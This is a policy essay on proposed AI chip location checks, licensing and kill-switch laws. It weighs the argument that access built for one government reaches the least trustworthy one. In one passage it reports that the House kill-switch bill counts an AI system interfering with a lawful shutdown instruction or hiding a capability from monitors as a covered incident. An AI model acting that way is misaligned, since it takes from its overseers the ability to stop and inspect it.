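# Mandated AI Oversight Mechanisms and the Problem of the Least Trustworthy Jurisdiction

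## What the proposals would require and what the objection says

Mandated AI oversight mechanisms are functions that a law would require companies to build into AI chips, data centres or AI models so that officials can check how people use them or stop that use. An AI chip is a processor, such as a data-centre GPU, built for training and running large AI models. In late 2026 the US Congress was weighing one bill on tracking exported chips and another on shutting down dangerous AI systems, and members of both houses of the British Parliament have also proposed shutdown powers. All of these plans raise the practical question of who else can use a chip's ability to report its position, or to stop working on command, once a law requires that ability.

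Lawmakers look to chips partly because a chip is a physical object in one place and very few companies can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule that applied only to them would leave nearly all other computing alone.

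### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals differ most in how much power they give their operators. The mildest lets the operator learn a fact, while others let the operator inspect a model, restrict what a chip can do, or stop a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms along similar lines, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Enforcement can usefully be split into limits and shutdowns, because only a limit leaves the owner some use of the chip.

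Location verification means checking which country or site a chip is in. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on exported chips, would allow facility inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the signal version, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which only that chip could have produced. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, though congestion and indirect routes on the internet keep the estimate rough. Whoever runs the servers or reads the inspectors' reports has the power to know where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues have an outside regulator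 in mind; under the Chip Security Act, the US Commerce Department would choose the method, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Location verification alone does not stop a chip from working, wherever it turns out to be.

Mandatory model access would put AI developers under a legal duty to let officials query, inspect or copy a model. Querying shows an official only how the model answers, while copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, gives the official the model itself. Governments now get much of their access by agreement. Ansari notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, works by arrangement with developers and has no statutory mandate. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports that many technology companies have agreed to show models to US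 agencies, though no law requires it. A mandate would give a regulator or testing institute the power to compel access. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to limit that power by running the regulator's tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, so that the regulator never gets the weights and the developer never sees the tests.

On-chip governance uses functions built into AI chips to report on or limit how the chips are used. Some designs limit how many chips can work together. Training one of the most capable models can take more than 100,000 chips exchanging data at high speed, so a cap on connections between chips blocks the largest jobs without affecting small ones. In one design that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, only a trusted party such as a regulator could raise or lower the cap.

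Offline licensing goes further by letting a chip work only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence, which lasts for a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation, for instance in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or shuts off until its operator obtains a new licence. In a version from the research organisation RAND that Ansari cites, the chip drops to 1% of its computing performance. The licence issuer, which could be a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of governments acting together, can come close to shutting a chip down by refusing to renew its licence.

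A kill switch lets someone other than the operator stop a chip, a data centre or a model from working. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the company would keep the means of stopping its own model, and the government could order the company to use it. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", so the bill covers restricting a system as well as stopping it. Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it in the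 session after the November elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

*Alex Sobel's amendment*, a British Labour MP's proposal published by the campaign group ControlAI, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

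### Keys, signatures and control of the device

Most of the chip-based designs depend on cryptographic keys, which are long numbers used to encrypt data or to prove where it came from. In public-key cryptography, keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Anyone can then encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

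Signatures use the pair the other way round. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since.

A chip with its own private key can sign statements about its identity, software or state. This is called attestation, and it already exists in commercial products. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys that the manufacturer fuses into it, and it can issue signed reports that another processor checks, as Ansari describes. Attestation lets a distant server verify that a reply about location came from a particular chip, but only as long as the key inside that chip stays secret.

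Signatures on licences and updates go in the opposite direction, from an authority to the chip. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer stored in memory nobody can rewrite. Devices commonly check their firmware, the low-level software that runs them, in a similar way. Secure Boot, a standard feature of personal computers, will not start a machine whose firmware lacks a valid signature.

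This is why whoever controls the signing key controls the device. A chip can check that a signature is mathematically valid, but not who made it, under which country's law, or whether that person was acting freely. It cannot distinguish a licence issued by the proper regulator from one issued by a company under pressure from a foreign ministry, or by a thief with a copy of the key.

The firmware key matters most because it can move a chip from one level of power to another. O'Gara and colleagues observe that some mechanisms could be added by changing firmware or drivers, without new hardware, and that regulators could combine a location check with a lock on chips in prohibited places. A chip sold with only a reporting function might therefore later receive one that restricts its use. How far this could go depends on the hardware. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering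 but says off-switches embedded in the chip still need research and development.

Model weights are different because they have no signing key that stays with every copy. A company can stop a model running on its own servers, but it cannot switch off a copy whose weights someone else holds. The House bill seems to reflect this problem, since it would require officials deciding which systems to cover to consider how developers make their weights available. A company under a shutdown order would also have to preserve the weights, so the order would stop a model without destroying it.

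### Legal power, technical ability and use

Arguments about these laws often fail to distinguish a legal power to demand something, a technical ability to comply, and the actual use of either, though one can exist without another. In 2015 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, complained about messages that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. The state had the legal power but not the technical ability. Intel's On Demand scheme is close to the reverse, because Intel can withhold functions of a chip until customers buy a licence, but does so as an ordinary commercial arrangement without a government order.

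The U.S. House of Representatives bill separates the first two. One subsection would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. The next would let the Secretary order such a step only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a company could maintain this ability for years without ever receiving an order to use it. The term covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. It also covers cases where an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or hides a capability from monitors, and loss of control more generally. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

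Claims about how governments would use a kill switch need their own evidence. US export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government used existing law when Congress had passed no kill-switch act, so governments do not always need a purpose-built mechanism to cut off a model. The case doesn't show whether having one would make them do it more often.

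A critic who warns that the state will be able to turn off any large model and a sponsor who replies that the law allows this only in an emergency can both be right, because the critic is talking about ability and the sponsor about legal power. But the legal limits bind only the officials of the country that passed the law, while the ability to turn off the model exists wherever the product is used.

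### The jurisdiction argument

The objection starts from that gap. If one government compels a company to build a capability, any other government that can compel the company or steal the keys can use it too. Legislators should therefore judge the capability by the least trustworthy government that could use it, not by the one that asked for it.

This jurisdiction argument comes from the debate over encryption, in which officials wanted exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to reach data or systems otherwise designed to be closed to outsiders. An early attempt was the US government's Clipper Chip of the 1990s, an encryption device with a government master key. When the demand returned two decades later, 15 computer scientists and security experts responded in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They wrote that "the greatest impediment to exceptional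 access may be jurisdiction", and made the point largely through questions. If a British developer's messaging application has users in China, must the developer give access to the Chinese police? Which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part in an international scheme, and who would decide? To conclude from these questions that the worst government sets the standard, one needs further premises about what companies can refuse and what governments will demand.

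For an AI chip, the corresponding question is which governments can compel the holder of the signing key or steal the key. For a model on a company's servers, it is which governments can compel the company.

The main positions are these:

- Abelson and colleagues hold that legislators should reject exceptional access unless its advocates produce a concrete design and answer the questions about who would govern it.
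- Sponsors of the Chip Security Act hold that the technology to verify where chips are exists and that the United States needs it to prevent smuggling to China.
- The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, has called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America reported.
- O'Gara and colleagues hold that designers can build protections against government misuse into the hardware, including joint control, under which a capability works only if several independent parties approve.
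- Lieu and Clement-Jones hold that a government needs some last resort against an AI system that could cause a catastrophe.
- Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the kill-switch plans leave unclear who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.
- Critics concerned with sovereignty hold that a domestic kill switch does nothing about reliance on foreign technology, and Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for remote-disable authority to sit in one place.

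## The case that access built for one government reaches the worst one

Abelson and colleagues thought exceptional access would be risky even if only one agency in the world had it, though they did not object to police who carry out lawful surveillance orders and respect human rights. They thought jurisdiction made the problem worse. In 2015 the British government was promising a law to make companies, including American ones, open their systems to British police, and China had hinted that it might require the same. A company that built access for the FBI could expect other governments to ask for it next.

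### Who would hold the keys

People most often suggested key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of decryption keys and releases them to officials on legal demand. An app that encrypts each message with a separate key would also make a copy of each key for the escrow agent. Abelson and colleagues raised two technical objections and the procedural objection that nobody had said who would control the copies.

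They supposed that inside the United States, the FBI or another federal body could hold the keys, and courts could decide when state and local police might use them. They saw no such answer for anything that crossed a border. They asked whether French and German organisations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data when they could use a local one that didn't. They also asked whether messages between the United States and China would need keys in escrow with both governments and, if so, whether either government could open the messages alone. They concluded that any workable system would need global agreements that often went against the interests of the countries signing them, plus laws almost everywhere allowing companies to sell only compliant products.

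Abelson and colleagues rejected the idea of giving each country its own key because devices travel. Under such a scheme, every phone sold in the United States would carry an FBI key, every phone sold in France would carry a French one, and no government could open phones sold in another country. A phone that a visitor brings into the United States would therefore have no FBI key, and terrorism investigators are especially likely to want that phone. Loading a key at the border would not help much, since phones have no standard way to accept one and the practice would expose American travellers to malware from border guards elsewhere.

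If Alice writes to Bob in another country, her app would have to make the key available to the police of both countries, even if neither of them travels. Their conversation would be only as private as the less scrupulous police force allowed. Criminals could buy their software from a country outside the scheme.

A phone maker would also need a secure way to recognise requests from thousands of police agencies. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that most of the world's people lack the protection of careful statutes and independent judges. They asked whether a company could refuse to comply for fear of violating human rights.

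### The premises

Turned into an argument, these questions need five premises:

1. Once a company has a capability, it can no longer answer a government's demand with "we cannot". This is an empirical claim about technology and about how companies behave under pressure.
2. A global company is subject to the laws of many governments. This is a legal claim.
3. No accepted body sorts trustworthy governments from the others. Whether such a body exists is an empirical matter, but what makes a government trustworthy is partly a value judgement.
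4. A government or criminal with no legal claim on the capability may be able to steal it. This is an empirical claim.
5. Lawmakers should answer for foreseeable misuse by others of a capability that their law created. This is a value judgement.

A technology company that cannot open its users' messages can end discussion of a government's demand for them by saying so. Companies have kept themselves unable to open messages partly to avoid such demands, according to Just Security's *Why An Encryption Backdoor for Just the “Good Guys” Won’t Work*. A company that gave up this protection to help American police would have two options. It could comply with every government that asked, including Chinese police tracking dissidents and Saudi police hunting users of the gay dating app Grindr. Or it could judge each request on its merits, which it is not qualified to do and which would make it a target.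 Chinese law sets no upper limit on fines for refusing, and a company might also lose the Chinese market or see its employees jailed.

Many of the same computer scientists returned to the point when Apple planned client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks the owner's photos for child abuse images. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) wrote that "only policy decisions" would stop the scanning from spreading to other material that interests governments (quoted in Techdirt's *Client-Side Scanning Is An Insecure Nightmare*). Apple could have refused a government's request to widen the search, but it could not have said that it was unable to do so.

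But companies can sometimes do more than "we cannot" suggests. Phone makers already sign operating-system updates, and in 2015 the FBI sought court orders to make Apple write and sign a version of its software without one security feature. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts that Apple argued mainly that the statute behind the request did not cover such an order. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who has designed an exceptional-access scheme for phones, contends that it would add little to the risk people already run from the update key. Matthew Green, one of the 15 signatories of *Keys Under Doormats*, replied that makers use an update key perhaps once a month, while police would want an access key all the time, so more people would have to handle it. Green's reply seems right for phones, which police seize every day, but it shows that the premise is a matter of degree.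 It depends on how much a mandate adds to what the company can already do, and AI chip makers already sign firmware.

The legal premise is stronger for some companies than for others. A government can threaten the staff, customers and assets a company has on its territory, but a company with none there can usually ignore that government. Companies can also leave a country. Abelson and colleagues noted that Google had pulled all but its local sales staff out of China and Russia. The companies that sell the most abroad have the most to lose by leaving.

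In the 1990s, the United States sought something more modest than a body to sort governments by trustworthiness, and failed. It asked the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, to endorse key escrow, but Monteiro writes that only France and the United Kingdom backed the idea. The final guidelines let each member decide for itself. The United States does sort countries for its own export controls, but other governments have not agreed to be bound by its list. Demands for access also come from governments with good reputations. The Conversation (2025) notes that even Switzerland and the European Union have been looking for ways to deal with surveillance in an encrypted world.

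Theft requires no legal authority. Abelson and colleagues warned that a store of escrowed keys would be a concentrated target, because anyone who broke in could get everything the police could get. Engineers would normally protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but both precautions are impractical when police want data quickly. Speed would matter even more for an emergency shutdown than for a routine location check. By the time Abelson and colleagues wrote, intruders and insiders had already misused lawful wiretap systems in Greece and Italy. Even a company that could resist every foreign court would still have to protect the key from theft.

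A lawmaker's decision also depends on how much weight to give people abroad. A senator might accept that a foreign ministry will one day use an American-mandated capability against its own dissidents and still think the law worthwhile for the Americans it protects. Someone who gives equal weight to people abroad will judge the law differently. The two will disagree less about the risk of theft, because a thief can use the capability against the citizens of the country that required it.

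The argument is strongest against schemes with no technical flaw. Monteiro surveys cryptographic research that tries to make exceptional access safe. In one design, ARLEAS, police can read a message only after a judge has authorised it and the system has published information about the interception in a public ledger. Its designers admit that it cannot stop a judge and police officers who act maliciously together. In a country where judges do what the police want, such collusion is normal. Critics of this research object that better protocols don't settle what non-democratic states will do with them, a question that cryptography alone cannot answer.

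### How small risks add up

A little probability theory shows why the number of governments matters as well as the character of the worst one. Suppose that several governments can use a capability, and that government i misuses it in a given year with probability p_i. If they act independently, the chance that all of them behave is the product of the separate chances, (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) and so on. The chance that at least one misuses the capability is therefore:

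1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Here Π means "multiply together for every government". Each extra government multiplies the chance of a clean year by a number no greater than one, so the result is never less than the largest p_i, and well-behaved governments cannot cancel out a bad one.

The numbers in this paragraph are invented. If twenty governments each have an independent 3% chance of misusing a capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 46%, even though none of them looks alarming by itself. If nineteen governments have a 1% chance each and one has a 30% chance, the total is about 42%, and it drops to about 17% if the company can keep the worst government out. In both examples the total is higher than the worst government's own figure, so judging a capability by the least trustworthy government that could use it is a lenient test.

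This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that governments act independently, which is not realistic. Governments copy one another, and several might exploit the same flaw or pressure the same compliant company. Misuse would then be concentrated in fewer years, which lowers the chance of any misuse in a given year. In the extreme case, where all twenty governments misuse the capability only in the same years, that chance is 3%. Dependence can also raise the chance. If the first scandal led the company to withdraw the capability, so that no two governments ever misused it in the same year, the chance would be the sum of the individual chances, 60%. The average number of offenders is 0.6 a year in both cases, the same as if governments acted independently.

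Each p_i also combines the chance that a government gets hold of the capability with the chance that it then misuses it. A figure of 3% might come from a 20% chance of access and a 15% chance of misuse. If a better design cut the chance of access to 2%, each government's figure would fall to 0.3% and the total for twenty governments to about 6%. People who want to build protections into hardware are in effect arguing that better design can lower the chance of access, which is consistent with the formula. The formula also counts one improper location query the same as the shutdown of a hospital's chips, so it cannot rank mechanisms by the harm they might do.

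### From encryption to AI chips

In April 2025, the policy researcher Dean Ball applied the security part of the argument to AI hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) considered a form of on-chip governance that would examine a chip's computations to catch malicious uses of AI inside the United States. Ball acknowledged that such a mechanism would relieve AI companies of some of the work of monitoring their users, and that it would suit developers who publish their weights and cannot monitor their users. But it would create at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" in all the most advanced AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch everything the chips did. Ball also thought it might drive some AI use into an underground market.

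Ball's objection is narrower than the jurisdiction argument. Ball worried about surveillance by the US government and about intruders, citing the Chinese break-in to American telephone networks through wiretap systems, but not about foreign governments making legal demands. The surveillance worry also depends on the chip examining computations, so it does not apply to a function that reports only the chip's location. Ball did not oppose every rule on computing, and endorsed a proposal to ease permits for large data centres in exchange for strict cybersecurity requirements.

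Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, went further that August, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building such features into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and it argued that a kill switch would give all of these a single point of failure. Nvidia rejected supporters' comparison of a kill switch to a smartphone's remote-wipe function, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that function. It said a built-in kill switch would be more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

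The company also had a commercial reason to say this. The Trump administration had recently let it resume sales to China of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the authorities had also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their reliance on the chip. It attributed the denial to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. Nvidia needed to reassure Chinese buyers whatever the security merits, so its statement is weak evidence about how risky a carefully designed mechanism would be.

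Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives later told him in private that they could build the tracking the act requires, Newsroom America reported. They may still have thought it unwise. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. This is consistent with the distinction the company had drawn between software the owner controls and features someone else can operate.

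The H20 affair is better evidence for the premise about many governments. Beijing could summon Nvidia because Nvidia wanted to sell in China. If the company held a key that could disable its chips, Beijing could use the same leverage to demand that Nvidia hand over the key or use it.

Luke O'Grady applied the encryption argument to the Chip Security Act in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. American and allied customers buy the same chips as everybody else, so an adversary who found a weakness in the location function might learn where the chips in sensitive military systems are. O'Grady was more worried about later requirements, because the Senate bill tells officials to study ways of modifying illegally obtained chips. That could lead to a kill switch, though the bill does not require one. CSIS reads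 the draft as forbidding any feature that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The objection to location reporting therefore applies to the bill as written, but remote shutdown, the more serious concern, is a requirement that officials might add within two years.

Nvidia and O'Grady both cite the Clipper Chip as proof that backdoors fail. O'Grady says a researcher found a flaw in 1994 that allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor, but Monteiro says the flaw let users escape the escrow system, which threatened the government's access rather than the secrecy of users' calls. Nobody found a flaw that exposed encrypted data. Clipper lost support because of its cost, its likely effect on innovation and its poor prospects abroad, where companies expected few customers for a product that the US government could access but the customers' own governments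 could not. It is therefore a good precedent for the trouble that jurisdiction causes, but it gives little support to the claim that every backdoor leaks.

### How far the argument reaches

Even if all five premises are true, they establish only that a capability is available to the worst government, not that it will use it. It may have easier ways to get what it wants, fear discovery, or prefer not to start a fight with a company whose products it needs. Only the record of what governments have done can show how often they use such capabilities.

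The security case also has a gap, because nobody has shown that every useful form of exceptional access carries unacceptable risk, as the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum observes in a passage Monteiro quotes. Monteiro adds that a legislature could offset some of the risk by changing other laws. It might require access to phones but allow it only for serious crimes, or also forbid police to buy commercial hacking tools, and users might end up safer overall. Monteiro does not recommend this, and thinks privacy involves more than security. Such laws would not restrain foreign governments, though.

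Opponents of exceptional access do not reject every tool that could be misused. Several of the best-known, including Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau, have argued that rather than get exceptional access, police should exploit flaws that already exist in software, under strict rules. Thieves can steal hacking tools too, and in 2017 an intruder took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-unlocking tools to police. Bellovin, Landau and their co-authors accepted this kind of risk because they judged it smaller than the risk of building new weaknesses into everybody's devices. A rule against every tool that could be misused would also exclude signed software updates, since a government could order a company to sign a malicious one, yet security engineers want people to install updates.

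In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson and colleagues likened exceptional access to a rule that every aeroplane must be controllable from the ground. They wrote that such control might be welcome during a hijacking, but would be so complex, expensive and dangerous that nobody takes the idea seriously. That judgement weighs benefits against drawbacks, and it could change if a single hijacking threatened a catastrophe that nothing else could stop. The sponsors of AI kill-switch laws see the most capable AI systems as posing that kind of threat.

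## The case for checking where chips are without controlling them

Supporters of location verification want exported AI chips to report their approximate location, much as an airliner's transponder reports its position to air-traffic controllers without letting them steer the plane. An official would learn that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still somewhere near Malaysia, but could not read the owner's data or stop the chip from working. Supporters think chip smuggling to China is serious enough to justify this limited check, and that calling it a backdoor exaggerates what it exposes.

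### Smuggling and paperwork

US export controls are meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Sellers have relied heavily on end-user certificates, in which a buyer states who will use the goods and where. A front company can sign one as easily as a genuine customer can, and the certificate doesn't show whether the chips are later moved. Front companies and smuggling networks still get American chips past the controls, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the Republican sponsor of the Chip Security Act.

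Nobody knows how many chips take this route. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This uncertainty helps the supporters' case, because officials can't tell whether their controls work if they don't know the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

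In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The case involved hardware worth about $2.5 billion. By comparison, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from legal sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

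Investigators uncovered the alleged Super Micro scheme without location tracking, so the case doesn't prove that tracking would work. But by the prosecution's account, processors had already gone to Chinese buyers by then, and a location check might have raised the alarm while shipments were still going out. Earlier detection is the main benefit supporters expect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that it would make existing export controls more effective. Brian Mast, chair of the committee that approved it, wants confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

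### What a timed reply reveals

The signal method rests on simple arithmetic. Let t be the time between a server sending a challenge and receiving the chip's reply, and let c be the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The signal has to travel out and back, so the distance d between server and chip must satisfy:

d ≤ c × t / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, but it is probably nearer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is poor evidence that it is far away, although a fast reply is still good evidence that it is near.

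Suppose the server is in Singapore. A 1,500-kilometre radius around it covers peninsular Malaysia and parts of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, but stops well short of the Chinese mainland and the island province of Hainan. An export official could conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip was not in either place, but could not tell whether it was in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, which are about 300 kilometres apart.

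The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the chip's reply arrived in under about a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can easily take that long. Adding servers helps, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Even then, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, which might identify a city but not a building (cited in Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

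The chip's reply contains only the random number the server sent, signed with the chip's private key. The exchange shows which chip answered, roughly where it was, and that it was switched on and connected. Repeated checks would also show when each chip was online. They would not reveal the model running on the chip, the data passing through it or the work its owner was doing.

A commercial product may collect more data than a timing-based location check requires. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines reply times with telemetry, which is data servers send about their own condition, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Depending on the readings, telemetry could show how hard a customer's chips are working. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*,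 advises companies renting computing from the affected providers to clear up questions about the service. The timing method leaves workloads alone, but buyers would have to verify that each product does too.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga offered the most recent public text of the bill on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It covers chips that export rules already class as advanced, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. Ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic are exempt. The requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips in the United States.

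The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a country where it is not allowed. Those countries are the ones under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds. The department could accept:

- regular inspections or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
- declarations by an American company, its subsidiary or another firm the Secretary considers reliable that it still has all its chips under secure control (the bill calls these attestations, although a company makes them and not a chip);
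- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that gives significant confidence that a chip has not gone astray.

The Secretary could set different methods for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might only have to sign declarations for its data centres abroad, while a small firm in a country known for smuggling might have to accept inspectors and location signals. The bill does not require any location mechanism that involves changing the hardware, and it exempts contract manufacturers unless they also design the chips.

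The bill's reporting duty has gone from required to optional. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that enforces export controls, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would get reasonable time to make repairs before reporting. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the rule had to include this duty. If the final rule omits it, Commerce would rely more on another power in the bill, which lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or exports the chips.

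Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working, or make it work less well, outside an approved area. So nobody could argue that Congress had ordered Commerce to require an off-switch. But the law may still allow the department to require one, and the same list preserves all its other powers under export-control law. The wording is weaker than the outright ban that CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in the draft it read.

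### From introduction to the defence bill

Huizenga introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, led the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Huizenga's office says the vote was 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

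By mid-July the bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with two other measures on chip sales and chip-making equipment, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In August three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep the bills in the final defence act, while Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills.

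Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last missing approval on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling it "a significant endorsement". Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had by then agreed to attach all three bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The leaders had not released the final text on 4 December, so it was unclear whether the kill-switch clause had survived. Faisal's summary of the deal does not mention the clause. It lists location tracking or inventory monitoring but no shutdown function, which is consistent with the June text.

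The Semiconductor Industry Association's main complaint, that tracking might not be feasible, is weaker than it was in March. Nvidia's private assurance to Foster is some evidence against it, though Newsroom America reported that Nvidia's representatives never put the assurance in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Better evidence came at the end of November, when Nvidia, a member of the association, made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers. EconoTimes reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is enough to show that country-level checks work on real equipment. But a single large training job can use that many chips, so this does not show that tracking would work for every exported chip.

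The June text also includes some concessions to the industry. Commerce would have to analyse costs and use only techniques that were feasible when the law passed. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

The security objection is harder to settle because the risk depends on which methods Commerce chooses, and Congress will vote before it knows which those are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning about new weaknesses makes sense for signals, which need software that responds to outside requests, but much less sense for inspections, because counting chips in a warehouse adds no code to them.

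### Whether a narrow mandate widens

Critics fear that once every exported chip reports to an outside server, officials will require it to do more. The closest thing to a test of this is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for customers. Nvidia later required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

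On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, though it gave no start date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company described the free tool as a way to combat possible smuggling. Faisal notes that it can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

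Fleet Intelligence went from voluntary to compulsory for a class of customers within a year. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that remote wipe on phones is acceptable because the owner chooses it. A neocloud in Singapore will no longer be able to refuse Fleet Intelligence unless it buys its chips elsewhere.

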